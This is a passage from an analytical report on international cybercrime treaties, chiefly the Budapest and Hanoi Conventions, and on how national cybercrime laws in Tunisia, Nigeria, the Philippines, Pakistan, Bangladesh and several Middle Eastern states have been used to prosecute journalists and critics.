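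The UN replies that police need electronic evidence for almost every kind of crime and that the treaty protects human rights. The resolution adopting the treaty calls it an "effective tool" against crimes ranging from corruption to human trafficking. The EU has also supported the treaty. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) recommended that the EU join, and European governments voted against all seven deletions Iran proposed. Supporters in Europe emphasise that the treaty lets states cooperate with countries outside the Budapest Convention and still refuse abusive requests.

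Russia supports the treaty for different reasons and thinks it is too narrow. In its *Statement Head of Delegation* (2024), it objected to presenting the text as a "cyber" convention and called the revised references to human rights "another blunder". This opposition is some evidence that the safeguards matter, since Russia and Iran are unlikely to have tried so hard to remove wording that had no effect.

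Supporters can also make a good argument from the Budapest Convention, which requires parties to help one another collect electronic evidence of any criminal offence, with no minimum sentence. The Hanoi Convention's four-year threshold is restrictive by comparison. But a broad duty to share evidence is safer under the Budapest Convention, because its existing parties control which outside states join, whereas any state can join the Hanoi Convention.

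The critics are right that a government can use the definition of serious crime to bring a speech offence within the treaty by raising the penalty. They are less convincing when they suggest that other countries will then have to hand over the data, because C could refuse in every version of the example above. How often real governments will refuse is unknown, since the treaty is not yet in force.

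### Signatures and ratifications

Propp counted 96 signatories on 4 December 2026, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and about two-thirds of EU members, but not the United States. The three states that had ratified the convention were Azerbaijan, Vietnam and Qatar.

Meduza counted 81 signatures in August, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists thirteen more between 22 and 25 September, including India, Indonesia, Norway and the Netherlands. The number of ratifications has not changed since August. The convention will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. It is open for signature until 31 December 2026, after which states can still join by accession.

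Vietnam attached a reservation that weakens the safeguards. Article 63 lets parties take a dispute about the treaty's meaning to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out when it joins, as Vietnam did. If Vietnam used the convention to pursue a critic abroad, another party could protest that this violated Article 6 but could not use Article 63 to take Vietnam to court.

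## What national cybercrime laws did with the treaty offences

The Hanoi Convention is not yet in force, so nobody can say how national courts will interpret it. The Budapest Convention took effect in 2004, and many governments have since written cybercrime laws with its text available to them. They have used its offences for other purposes in five ways. Some dropped a qualifier from an offence, and some added an offence that the treaty does not require. Others raised the penalty for an existing crime when the accused used a computer, cited the treaty to justify measures it does not require, or re-enacted a repealed offence under a new name.

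Tunisia, Nigeria and the Philippines are parties to the convention. Pakistan and Bangladesh are outside it and had no duty to follow its wording.

| Country | Cybercrime law | Joined the Budapest Convention | Main speech offence | Longest prison term for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Decree-Law 54 of 2022 | March 2024 | False news (Article 24) | Five years, or ten if the target was an official, until September 2026; now six months or one year, for repeat offences only |
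| Nigeria | Cybercrimes Act 2015, amended 2024 | July 2022 | "Cyberstalking" (section 24) | Three years |
| Philippines | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 | March 2018 | Cyber libel | Eight years |
| Pakistan | Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016, amended 2025 | No | False information (section 26A) | Three years |
| Bangladesh | Acts of 2018 and 2023, ordinance of 2025 | No | Propaganda against the 1971 independence war (2018 act) | Ten years for a first offence |

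All three parties passed their laws before they joined. Tunisia's sequence is the most complicated. A first draft of its decree leaked in 2015, according to ARTICLE 19's January 2023 legal analysis. The government asked to join the convention in October 2017, according to the Tunisian news site Tunisie Numérique. The cabinet approved a new draft in June 2018 but never sent it to parliament. President Saied issued the decree on 13 September 2022, keeping most of the 2018 text and adding new crimes.

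Tunisia acceded to the convention on 8 March 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Tunisia becomes the 70th Party to Convention on Cybercrime* (2024). The convention took effect there on 1 July 2024, according to the treaty database of WIPO, a UN agency. The decree therefore came almost five years after Tunisia applied and 18 months before it acceded. Sonia Dahmani made her sarcastic remark on television in May 2024, after Tunisia had acceded but before the convention bound it.

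### Dropping a qualifier

A legislature can copy a treaty offence nearly word for word and still change whom it covers by leaving out one condition.

| Offence | Budapest Convention | National text |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | Intentional access "without right" | Philippines: "without right", but no mention of intent. Tunisia: access must be "illegal" |
| Data interference | Intentional damage or deletion | Philippines: "intentional or reckless". Tunisia: no mention of intent |
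| System interference | Intentional and "serious" hindering | Philippines: any hindering, and recklessness is enough |
| Computer fraud | Intentional, with a dishonest aim of gain | Tunisia: no mention of a dishonest aim |

The Philippines changed the offence of system interference the most. Suppose a student writes a program to collect public spending records from a ministry's website, ignores a warning about the load, and slows the site down for an hour. She commits no offence under the treaty, because she did not mean to hinder the site and the hindrance was hardly serious. A Philippine prosecutor could charge her with reckless hindering.

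The Tunisian column is based on ARTICLE 19's analysis, and some of its criticisms are stronger than others. ARTICLE 19 prefers "without right" to "illegal" because the treaty's phrase also excuses conduct justified by a legal defence or another principle. That difference is small in a country whose courts already recognise such defences. ARTICLE 19 also objects that Tunisia's forgery offence does not require dishonest intent, but the convention makes that requirement optional for forgery. The requirement is compulsory for fraud, so the criticism of Tunisia's fraud offence is valid.

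Tunisia's Article 17 on hacking tools is more lenient than the treaty in one respect, because it excuses conduct needed for scientific research or information security. But it lacks the treaty's broader exemption for anyone who deals in a tool for a non-criminal purpose.

National laws can also define hacking offences more narrowly than the treaty's minimum definition. Pakistan's 2016 act punishes unauthorised access only if the person had a dishonest intention, and the maximum sentence is three months in prison. Nigeria's act applies only if the person acted for a fraudulent purpose and obtained data "vital to national security". A reporter who opens an unlocked government folder is at less risk under either act than under the treaty's minimum definition. Neither government was reluctant to punish, however. Pakistan now allows up to three years in prison for false information, twelve times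 the maximum for unauthorised access.

### Offences the treaty does not require

The offences these countries added have put journalists in far more danger. Article 24 of Tunisia's decree has two main paragraphs. The first punishes anyone who deliberately uses information networks to produce, spread, publish, send or prepare false news, false data, rumours or forged documents. The person must intend to violate the rights of others, harm public security or national defence, or spread terror. The second covers false news and personal data used to defame people, harm them "materially or morally", or incite attacks or hate speech. Until September 2026 the penalty was five years in prison and a fine of 50,000 dinars, about $17,000, and both doubled if the target was a public official.

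The Budapest Convention contains nothing like this. When Tunisia drafted the decree, the Convention's only content offence, apart from copyright, concerned child sexual abuse material. On paper, the article's mental element is demanding, because the prosecutor must prove a harmful aim. But ARTICLE 19 points out that the offence requires neither actual harm nor a concrete risk of it, so the case depends on what a judge believes the speaker wanted. A rumour need not be false to be covered. ARTICLE 19 also suggests that the word "promote" could cover a "like" on social media. The text allows that reading, though a prosecutor would still have to prove the aim.

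Tunisian authorities have regularly defended the decree as a means of fighting cybercrime, false information and attacks on people and public order, according to *Décret 54 : La Tunisie assouplit les peines, les critiques internationales persistent* (Haddad, 2026). They have mainly prosecuted commentary. Dahmani has faced at least five cases, all about things she said in the media, according to CPJ's *Beyond Decree 54* (2026). On 13 April 2026, while she was on conditional release, a court sentenced her to another 18 months. The authorities have not enforced the sentence, but they could at any time. Her sister Ramla told CPJ that this threat silences the family, who now have to think that "if we speak up, she could be taken to prison the next day".

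In July 2025 a court sentenced the broadcaster Mohamed Boughaleb to two years under Article 24 for a Facebook post, although his lawyers argued that he had not written it and presented an expert's digital analysis, according to CPJ's *The law powering Tunisia’s crackdown on the press*. A tighter definition of false news would not have helped him much, since he denied writing the post.

Two other additions have drawn less attention. Article 21 sets five years in prison for deliberately misusing other people's data but does not define misuse, so it could reach a journalist who works from a leaked file. Article 26 punishes the publication of images of physical or sexual violence. France has a comparable crime, but ARTICLE 19 notes that the French text exempts professional reporting and images published as evidence for a court. Tunisia's text has no such exception, so a witness who posts a video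 of a police beating could commit the offence.

Nigeria called its added offence "cyberstalking". The original section 24 applied even to a single message, although the name suggests repeated harassment of one victim. One clause covered anything "grossly offensive" or of an indecent or menacing character. Another covered messages that the sender knew to be false and sent to cause annoyance, inconvenience, insult, "needless anxiety" or any of several other effects. The wording closely follows India's section 66A, which the Indian Supreme Court had struck down less than two months before Nigeria's president signed the act in May 2015.

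The stated target of Nigeria's cybercrime act was internet fraud. *How Anti-Cybercrime Laws Are Being Weaponized to Repress Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that more than two dozen journalists there have faced prosecution under it. Police arrested the publisher Agba Jalingo in 2019 and charged him under section 24 after he accused a state governor of corruption. A court later acquitted him. Uganda has a similar offence, and police there charged two people from an online broadcaster with cyberstalking the president, according to Brouillette and colleagues.

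Nigerian and regional judges disagreed about section 24. Solomon Okedara, a digital rights lawyer, challenged it as vague, and in 2019 the Court of Appeal in Lagos upheld it as clear enough. In a case brought by a Nigerian organisation, the Laws and Rights Awareness Initiative, the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS held that the section violated the right to free expression in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and told Nigeria to repeal or amend it.

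Parliament amended the section in February 2024, removing "grossly offensive" and "annoyance". According to CJR, the main speech clause now covers messages that the sender knows to be false and intends to cause a "breakdown of law and order" or endanger lives. The maximum sentence is still three years. Sadibou Marong of Reporters Without Borders calls the new text vague as well, but it is less vague than that suggests, because a court can at least ask whether an article was false, whether the reporter knew it was, and whether the reporter wanted disorder. An honest report on corruption should not meet any of these conditions.

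Arrests continued after the amendment. Three months later, in May 2024, armed police seized the reporter Daniel Ojukwu on a street in Lagos. They held him incommunicado and told him only on the fourth day that he was accused of breaching the Cybercrime Act, over an article alleging corruption in the president's office. In September 2025 the State Security Service charged the activist and former presidential candidate Omoyele Sowore under the amended section for posts that called President Bola Tinubu a criminal.

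Such cases can deter reporting without ending in conviction. Police arrested four journalists from the newspaper *The Informant247* two weeks before the president signed the amendment, over a series on corruption at a state-run polytechnic. The prosecution never presented any evidence, and a court dismissed the case eleven months later. Okedara told CJR that prosecutors usually cannot prove the elements of the offence, but that the arrests and endless trials persuade other reporters to drop stories. The amendment gave the accused a better defence in court but put no new condition on arrest, which was the main punishment for most of these journalists.

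### A longer sentence for using a computer

The Philippines' 2012 cybercrime act took the existing crime of libel from the Revised Penal Code of 1930 and applied it to computers. The code defines libel as a public and malicious accusation that tends to dishonour someone. It presumes malice, even if the accusation is true, unless the accused can show a good motive. A separate section of the act raises the penalty by one degree for any crime in the code committed using information technology, which increased the maximum sentence for libel from four years and two months to eight years.

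The convention has no libel offence and doesn't ask states to punish older crimes more heavily when they happen online. In *Disini v. Secretary of Justice* (2014), the Philippine Supreme Court nevertheless upheld national provisions on cyber libel and heavier penalties for crimes committed online. It reasoned that cyber libel was not a new crime, since the penal code already punished libel by "similar means". It justified the heavier penalty by arguing that people who use the internet often evade identification and can reach more victims.

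Those are good reasons to punish online fraud more severely, but they don't fit a newspaper well, because it prints its own name and usually the reporter's. The court did narrow the offence by ruling that only the author of a post can commit cyber libel, and that people who like, comment on or share it cannot be prosecuted for helping. It also struck down section 19, which let the Department of Justice block online material that appeared to break the law. The court said an official who could do this without a warrant would be "judge, jury, and executioner all rolled into one", as quoted by Media Defence.

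The case of Maria Ressa, who co-founded the news site Rappler and later shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, shows how much a heavier penalty can change. In May 2012, Rappler published an article that linked the businessman Wilfredo Keng to the country's chief justice and to alleged crimes. The cybercrime act was not passed until that September. In February 2014, Rappler corrected a misspelt word in the article, and prosecutors treated the corrected page as a new publication, which brought it under the act.

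Keng's 2017 complaint would also have been too late under the one-year limit for ordinary libel. But the trial court held that cyber libel, because it carries a longer sentence, fell under a general law with a twelve-year limit. In June 2020 it convicted Ressa and the article's author, Reynaldo Santos, and sentenced them to a maximum of six years in prison. The Court of Appeals upheld the convictions in 2022 and added several months to the maximum. Ressa, who was free on bail, took the case to the Supreme Court.

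President Duterte's office said the case was a private dispute that did not involve the government, and the complainant, Keng, was a private citizen. Brouillette and colleagues place the conviction at the end of years of official harassment of Rappler, which had exposed corruption around Duterte. Both accounts can be true, because a libel law lets a private person start a prosecution that the state also wants.

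In *Causing v. People* (October 2023), the Philippine Supreme Court held that the time limit for prosecuting cyber libel is one year from when the complainant discovers the post. The decision ruled out the twelve-year limit for future cases. It left unchanged the higher sentence, the presumption of malice and the idea that correcting a typing error can count as republishing a post.

Tunisia raised penalties differently. Its press law, Decree-Law 115 of 2011, already covered defamation and hate speech, and the 2022 decree created overlapping crimes with heavier sentences, so prosecutors could choose between them. For distributing child sexual abuse material, the press law allows one to three years and the 2022 decree six. Few people would object to the heavier sentence in that case, but prosecutors have the same choice over a journalist's article. This is why CPJ wants prosecutors to go back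 to the press law, and not just for Article 24 to be rewritten. The two countries are not unusual, since a 2017 study by the Association for Progressive Communications, quoted by Media Defence, found heavier punishments for online than for offline speech in India, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan and Thailand.

### Citing the treaty

Article 1 of Tunisia's decree presents the whole law as support for international efforts against cybercrime, under agreements that Tunisia has ratified. The Budapest Convention was not one of those agreements in 2022. Article 1 also applies this description to every article, whether or not a treaty requires it, so a reader who knows that the convention requires a law on illegal access could easily assume that it requires Article 24 too.

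It is easy to make the same mistake about the decree's rules on evidence. They require telecommunications providers to keep data on all their customers' identities, traffic and locations for at least two years. The convention provides only for preserving existing data in a specific investigation. It also requires judicial or other independent supervision where appropriate, but ARTICLE 19 could not find a clear equivalent in the decree.

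Philippine legislators borrowed more directly. They took the phrase "specified communications", which failed to limit their traffic-data power in *Disini*, from Article 20 of the convention. The government could therefore cite the treaty, and the judges accepted that the convention calls for a power of this kind, but they still struck the section down. In the convention, the phrase operates alongside a separate article on supervision and limits. The Philippine law adopted the power without that supervision, so the phrase did not limit the power as it had in the convention.

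Critics also cite the treaty, and sometimes claim more than it supports. In a joint statement, Reporters Without Borders, the Tunisian journalists' union and other groups argue that the decree is unlawful because it goes beyond the Budapest Convention by punishing defamation, insult and fake news, and Tunisia's constitution ranks treaties above national laws. But the convention sets only a minimum, so adding a crime does not conflict with it. The groups would have a stronger argument under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Tunisia has also ratified and which limits what a state may punish.

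There is little evidence that citing the treaty persuaded anyone domestically. Tunisian officials have mostly defended Article 24 as protection against false news, without claiming that a treaty obliged them to pass it. When Tunisia acceded, its communications ministry said the reasons were better coordination against cybercrime and protection for victims, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Tunisia Officially Accedes to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2024).

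Accession may have made the decree look more respectable abroad. A month before accession, Council of Europe staff met foreign embassies in Tunis, and its *CyberSouth+: Briefing to local Embassies on Tunisia’s accession* (2024) mentions a discussion of "necessary reform" of Tunisian law. The organisation then accepted Tunisia with Article 24 still in force and promised to cooperate on further reforms. Police arrested Dahmani two months after accession.

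### Old offences under new names

Bangladesh has gone furthest in repealing a speech offence and then re-enacting much of it. Section 57 of its Information and Communication Technology Act of 2006 punished online material that was false, obscene, harmful to law and order or to the image of the state, or hurtful to religious feeling. After years of protest from journalists, the government repealed the section in the Digital Security Act of 2018. The new act divided much of its content into separate crimes of publishing offensive or false information, hurting religious sentiment, defamation, and disturbing law and order. It also added a crime of "propaganda" against the 1971 war of independence or the country's founding leader, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

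The government said it needed the act to make the internet safe. In May 2020 the authorities arrested the writer Mushtaq Ahmed and the cartoonist Ahmed Kabir Kishore over Facebook posts, several of which criticised the response to the pandemic. Ahmed died in prison in February 2021 after nine months in custody. Kishore was released on bail the following month and said officers had tortured him.

By 2023 the law minister, Anisul Huq, had conceded that people misused the act and had announced a replacement meant to prevent this. The Cyber Security Act of 2023 removed prison for defamation, leaving a fine of up to 2.5 million taka, and shortened several other sentences. But it kept most of the crimes in much the same words, and cases begun under the 2018 act continued.

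Substantial reform came only after student-led protests drove out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024. In May 2025 the interim government replaced the 2023 act with an ordinance that dropped nine sections, including those on propaganda and defamation, and cancelled the cases brought under them. The government's law adviser, Asif Nazrul, said that only two kinds of speech offence remained, one on sexual abuse and harassment and the other on religious hatred that incites violence. The 2023 reform had not cancelled old cases. Police in India kept using section 66A for years after it was void, which suggests that cancelling old cases is the part of the ordinance most worth copying.

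Pakistan's version is less exact. Section 20 of its 2016 act set a prison term of up to three years for knowingly spreading false information that intimidated a person or harmed their reputation or privacy. In February 2022 the government amended it by ordinance, saying it had to stop fake news. The ordinance raised the maximum sentence to five years and extended protection from individuals to institutions, which would have let the army or a ministry be treated as the victim. That April the Islamabad High Court struck down the ordinance and the part of Section 20 that covered harm to reputation.

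Three years later parliament passed section 26A, the vague ban on alarming false information. Unlike the 2022 ordinance, it doesn't mention reputation, and its maximum sentence is three years rather than five. But it restores the ordinance's main effect, because a prosecutor no longer needs an individual victim and can argue that a report that embarrasses an institution causes unrest. In March 2025 investigators in Karachi arrested Farhan Mallick, who runs the online channel Raftar, under section 26A and other provisions, for content they described as hostile to the state. A court released him on bail in April.

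Governments can restore penalties as well as offences. Niger enacted a cybercrime law in 2019 and later removed prison sentences for online defamation, insults and spreading data likely to disturb public order, partly because the authorities had used those offences against journalists. CJR reports that General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who took power in a 2023 coup, signed an order restoring the prison sentences.

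### A softer decree and a harder charge

Tunisia corrected its own law on 30 September 2026, when Saied replaced Article 24 by another decree. A first offence now carries a fine of 10,000 to 20,000 dinars (roughly $3,400 to $6,700) and no prison term, according to Xinhua's *Tunisia amends cybercrime law to replace prison terms with fines* (2026). A repeat offence carries six months in prison and a fine of 50,000 dinars. Penalties still double if the target is an official. The prison terms are now far below the four years that would make the offence a serious crime under the Hanoi Convention.

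The forbidden conduct has barely changed. According to allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), the new wording still covers false news, rumours, harm to public security and damage to reputation. A commentator with a weekly programme could become a repeat offender within a month, and could then go to prison for a year for mocking the president.

Saied's motive can only be inferred. Amara (2026), in *Tunisian president eases cybercrime penalties after rights groups' criticism*, called the change a rare retreat and noted that it came hours after civil society groups, led by the UGTT trade union, announced a national protest march. Haddad observes that the amending decree gives no such reason. Reporters Without Borders welcomed the amendment as a step in the right direction but considered it insufficient. The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, said that the amendment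 and three other decrees issued the same day were contrary to international human rights law.

People convicted under the old text should benefit from the amendment, because Article 15 of the covenant entitles offenders to a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. Before the amendment, at least four journalists and commentators with recent prison sentences were free but could be arrested at any moment, and two more were in exile, according to CPJ's *Neither free nor imprisoned* (2026). Two months after the amendment, Dahmani still faced prison sentences under the decree.

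Tunisian prosecutors had also stopped relying on Article 24. Police arrested the radio journalists Mourad Zghidi and Borhen Bsaies in the same month they arrested Dahmani, and courts convicted both men under the decree. After the two had served their reduced sentences, the authorities kept them in prison and opened investigations into money laundering and illicit enrichment. In January 2026 a Tunis court sentenced each of them to three and a half years. Zghidi's daughter Yesmine told CPJ that the financial charges were retaliation.

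Zied el-Heni, who edits the news site Tunisian Press, received a one-year sentence in May 2026 for a Facebook post criticising another journalist's prosecution. On 27 October, four weeks after the softer Article 24 took effect, a court convicted him on four terrorism-related charges and sentenced him to four years in prison and five years of police supervision. In a statement carried by allAfrica, the Committee to Protect Journalists links the second case to his journalism and commentary as well.

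## Whether treaties cause the misuse

Tunisia, Nigeria and the Philippines all passed their cybercrime laws before they joined the Budapest Convention, and their prosecutors mostly used offences that the convention does not contain. Treaties may still have contributed to the misuse, since a government can borrow from a text it has not joined, and these countries are too few to support a general conclusion.

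Critics seldom set out the whole case against the treaties. It needs four premises:

1. The wording of treaty offences is loose.
2. States copy that wording into their own laws.
3. Prosecutors use the copied words against critics.
4. Without the treaty, those laws would be weaker or would not exist.

If one of these fails for a particular treaty, the treaty may still do harm, but not through its wording.

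### How loose the wording is

Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the Budapest Convention's wording just before the UN began work on a global treaty. Like ARTICLE 19, it objected that the hacking offences could be used to prosecute security researchers. It also pointed out that Article 15, on human rights safeguards, covers police procedure but not the offences themselves. Both objections are sound, but the convention contains few provisions on speech that a government could exploit.

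*Global (re-)framing of cybercrime* (Wang, 2024) compares eight cybercrime treaties, which 128 states have joined through six regional organisations. The Arab Convention and a directive of the West African bloc ECOWAS require a complete ban on pornography. These two texts, along with the Malabo Convention and an agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security group that includes China and Russia), also treat the use of information technology as a reason for heavier punishment. The Philippines raised its penalty for online libel without any treaty requirement to do so, but a party to one of these four texts could defend a similar increase as a treaty commitment. Brouillette and colleagues add that the Malabo Convention's offence on racist material has no exception for journalism or research.

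### How far states copy it

The best evidence of copying comes from the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013 – 2025* (2026). By the end of 2025, 164 of the 193 UN members (85%) had used the Budapest Convention as a guideline or source for their own laws, up from 124 in January 2013. Most of the convention's offences were "largely in place" in 134 countries, up from 70 in 2013. Only 97 states had joined, signed or received an invitation to join, so at least 67 had drawn on the treaty without a formal tie to it.

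The organisation that runs the convention conducted the survey through the same office that trains governments to apply the treaty. The office calls the survey a "cursory overview". It counts a country as a user if the structure or concepts of "at least some provisions" reflect the convention, which is a low bar. It warns in a footnote that a country can have the offences largely in place without its law necessarily being fully in line with the treaty. A law that omitted the word "intentionally" could therefore still count. These caveats make the survey weaker evidence that countries implement the treaty well, but they matter less for the claim that its influence is wide.

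National laws can resemble a treaty without having been copied from it. Wang considers the Budapest Convention the only cybercrime treaty with the institutional capacity to shape national law, and notes that Pacific island states that have not joined it have adopted its provisions. But Wang also suggests that hacking offences may look alike because people everywhere object to the same harmful conduct. Oppenheimer (2021), in *Developing Digital Capacity*, gives an example of how a country might see the need for such an offence without a treaty. Police in the Philippines arrested the alleged author of the ILOVEYOU virus but had to release him without charge because no Philippine law forbade writing malware.

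### Which offences catch critics

A comparison of regions suggests that hacking offences copied from the Budapest Convention do not by themselves lead to prosecutions of journalists. Most of these offences are in place in 46 of Europe's 48 states, compared with 21 of 42 in Asia. Yet when Brouillette and colleagues looked for countries where cybercrime laws were increasingly used against journalists, they drew their 30 from Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. The comparison is rough because they did not survey Europe, where some governments do jail journalists. Most Europeans can also take a case to the European Court of Human Rights.

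All 30 laws in the International Press Institute's review had vague or overbroad bans on false news. All 30 also covered "cyberterrorism", often defining it poorly or not at all. The Budapest Convention doesn't require either kind of provision. Prosecutors in Zimbabwe charged two journalists with transmitting false data because of an article about a local cemetery, and prosecutors in Pakistan charged Shahzeb Jillani with cyberterrorism for reporting on enforced disappearances.

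The review cannot show how common such misuse is because of how its countries were chosen. The selection would have excluded a country with the same provisions but no prosecutions, and one that jails reporters only under its penal code. For the same reason, the review cannot show that false-news provisions lead to arrests. That would require a comparison with countries that leave journalists alone, some of which may also have such provisions.

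The paper gives some evidence of where the provisions came from. Governments moved anti-terrorism measures from their criminal codes into their cybercrime laws, and some did the same with emergency bans on false news from the COVID-19 pandemic. Both sources are domestic, although many of the terrorism laws followed Security Council resolution 1373. The paper concludes that bad national laws have "largely outpaced or persisted despite" the regional treaties, which is different from saying that the treaties caused them.

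Indonesia has not joined the Budapest Convention, and figures from there fit this account. SAFEnet, a Southeast Asian digital rights group, counted at least 626 cases between 2013 and 2023 in which someone reported an Indonesian citizen to the police under the defamation, hate speech or insult articles of the country's electronic information law. SAFEnet's director gives the figure in *How Are Cybercrime Laws Weaponized to Legalize Repression?*, published by the International Forum for Democratic Studies. The convention has no such articles, though its separate protocol on racist material is close to the hate speech article.

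States have copied the Budapest Convention widely, but the provisions that prosecutors use most against speech are usually offences that states added themselves. This is the main difficulty for the argument that the treaty causes the misuse. The argument is stronger when journalists and researchers are accused of hacking, though even there the best-known American law is older than the treaty.

### The Middle Eastern cases and the 2004 model law

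Another international text comes closer to meeting the premises. *Who Will Be Left to Defend Human Rights?* (2021), by the Gulf Centre for Human Rights with a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, documents 225 incidents between May 2018 and October 2020 in which ten governments violated the right of activists, journalists and academics to free expression online.

| Country | Incidents | First cybercrime law |
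|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 112 | 2007 |
| Jordan | 35 | 2010 |
| Oman | 16 | 2011 |
| Kuwait | 14 | 2015 |
| Iraq | 12 | None |
| Syria | 11 | 2012 |
| Bahrain | 8 | 2014 |
| Iran | 8 | 2009 |
| Qatar | 5 | 2014 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4 | 2006 |

The researchers counted each named person as one incident, but they also counted a group of unknown size as one. They relied on English-language sources and assume that they missed cases. The low figures for Iran and the Emirates may therefore reflect the difficulty of reporting from there more than people's freedom to write.

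None of the ten countries belongs to the Budapest Convention. A more direct source for their laws is a model law that the United Arab Emirates drafted and the Arab League adopted in 2004. Articles 20 to 22 of the model law punish online content "contrary to the public order and morals", help for terrorist groups, and obtaining or disclosing confidential government information. The Emirates passed its own version in 2006, and Saudi Arabia passed a similar law the next year. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights finds similar restrictions in the Iranian and Jordanian laws that followed, and traces elements of five later national laws to the model.

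Here governments copied loosely worded provisions about speech from the model law. Saudi prosecutors used the country's cybercrime law to charge all the women's rights defenders arrested in a sweep in May 2018. But the model law was not a treaty. It spread speech offences across the region without obliging anybody to do anything, which is an uncomfortable lesson for treaty drafters. The League's treaty, the Arab Convention, came at the end of 2010, after four countries that account for 159 of the 225 incidents had adopted their first cybercrime laws. The convention may have encouraged later laws, such as those that replaced the first ones in Jordan and the Emirates, but it cannot have caused the Saudi law of 2007.

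### What would have happened without a treaty

Iraq had no cybercrime law during those years, but the researchers still found 12 incidents there. In the other nine countries, the authorities also used penal codes, press laws and terrorism laws. MENA Rights Group's *From online dissent to terrorism* describes governments across the region using counter-terrorism laws in the same way, especially since the uprisings of 2011. Removing one law takes little power from a government that has several others to use. When Tunisia softened its false-news offence, for example, prosecutors could still bring terrorism charges.

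The timing of cybercrime laws is also evidence against the fourth premise, though less decisive. In *Banking system stability*, Cumming, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) count 19 states with a cybercrime law before 2000, when the Budapest Convention was still a draft, and 53 more by 2010. Nobody can say how many of the later laws governments would have passed without the convention.

False-news laws have also spread well beyond authoritarian states. *Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman 2025) counts national laws on online falsehood since 1995 and finds the steepest recent growth in the UN's group of Western European and other states. Many of these laws regulate platforms rather than punish speakers, so the count does not measure repression. But it shows that governments of every sort have wanted such laws, even though no cybercrime treaty calls for them.

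Statistical research has not established whether treaties cause the misuse of vague criminal laws, but two studies have examined how national cybersecurity strategies spread. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024) applied a survival model, which estimates what makes a country adopt something sooner, to strategies from 1999 to 2018. They found that international organisations, and alliances in particular, probably explain how the strategies spread. Oppenheimer studied strategies in more than 100 states and found that contact with outside experts sped up adoption only when a technical ministry controlled the policy. The example of economic and security partners sped it up only when a security or economic ministry was in control. Both studies support the idea that cyber policy spreads between governments, but they cover planning documents rather than criminal laws.

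Cumming and colleagues studied how cybercrime laws affect banks. Because countries passed their laws in different years, the researchers could compare banks before and after a law while allowing for worldwide trends. They found that the stability of individual banks rose by 0.69% on average, and that of banking systems by about 26%. Someone could apply the same method to arrests of journalists, using the year each country joined a treaty or copied from one, but no published study appears to have done so. It would be harder than the banking study, because governments choose when to join, and one already reforming its courts may be more likely to apply. A fall in arrests after joining might then result mostly from those reforms rather than the treaty.

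### Legitimacy, training and cooperation

A treaty can help a repressive government even if none of the wording in that government's laws comes from the treaty. Human Rights Watch feared in 2021 that a UN convention would legitimise abusive practices and set the standard for countries that were still writing their laws. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Freedom of expression on the Internet at risk from anti-cybercrime laws* (2025) makes a similar prediction about the resulting convention.

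Legitimacy is hard to measure, but the Gulf Centre's earlier study has a good example. In a 2007 report, a UN commission for western Asia said the Emirati law complied with European standards on cybercrime legislation. The commission acknowledged general concerns about restricting content but did not recommend that such laws respect human rights obligations. An official could have quoted a UN body in defence of the law, even though the law's speech offences had no counterpart in the Budapest Convention. Tunisia gained legitimacy in a similar way, though to a lesser degree, when it joined that convention without changing its false-news article.

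Training reaches more states than treaty membership does, since 186 have taken part in the Council of Europe's cybercrime activities. The organisation says that some governments hold back from passing laws they cannot yet apply. If so, training removes a reason for holding back, which is welcome where the law deals with fraud but much less so where the same police unit investigates insults to the president. All nine Middle Eastern countries with cybercrime laws have set up special units or courts to enforce them, though this does not show that foreign trainers helped to build those bodies. Human Rights Watch itself recommends more training, on handling requests for data lawfully, so the content of the training probably matters more than the amount.

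The way donors measure progress is a clearer problem. The Council of Europe's survey records how many countries have adopted the convention's offences and police powers. It does not record whether they have added speech offences or whether their safeguards work, so a country can appear to make progress while its law becomes more dangerous to journalists. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's monitoring had the same gap after 2001.

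Critics expect the most direct harm from cooperation between governments. FDD (2025), an American think tank, argues that Russia could use the Hanoi Convention to "force" Washington to accept, or even assist, trumped-up prosecutions. "Force" is too strong, because the treaty lets a state refuse a request aimed at someone's political opinions. The risk is greater between governments that are willing to cooperate, but they often do so without a treaty. Iraqi intelligence officers helped Iran seize the journalist Ruhollah Zam, whom Iran then tried and executed. The United Arab Emirates sent the women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul back to Saudi Arabia in 2018.

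A treaty could still make such help easier and more routine. The banking study offers an indirect hint of this, since cybercrime laws did more for stability in countries with more extradition treaties. We can only guess whether cooperation strengthens abusive laws in the same way until the Hanoi Convention is in force.

### What the treaties leave unsaid

The most persuasive charge against the Budapest Convention is that it lists what states must punish but contains almost nothing about what they must not punish. In its 2025 report, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights blames a "legal vacuum" for governments filling their cybercrime laws with speech offences. It argues that regulation since Budapest has concentrated on technical crimes without a clear framework of guarantees for free expression. On this view the treaties contain too little law, which is the opposite of the four-premise argument.

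"Vacuum" is an exaggeration. Global Partners Digital's *An ever tightening net* (2024) examines such laws in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye and notes that most of the governments concerned have already joined treaties that protect free expression. Those governments ignored the limits they had accepted, which should also lower expectations of what another sentence about human rights in a cybercrime treaty would achieve.

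A treaty's silence on vague offences still affects what international bodies feel able to criticise. A 2013 UN study of cybercrime reviewed the regional treaties, including the Arab Convention. According to the Gulf Centre's 2021 report, the study expressed concern about laws against insulting heads of state but did not press governments on bans that protect "public morals" or prevent disorder, referring instead to the "leeway" countries have to set their own limits on speech. If a cybercrime treaty had ruled out such offences, the UN experts would have had a firmer standard to apply.

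### Treaties as a standard for reformers

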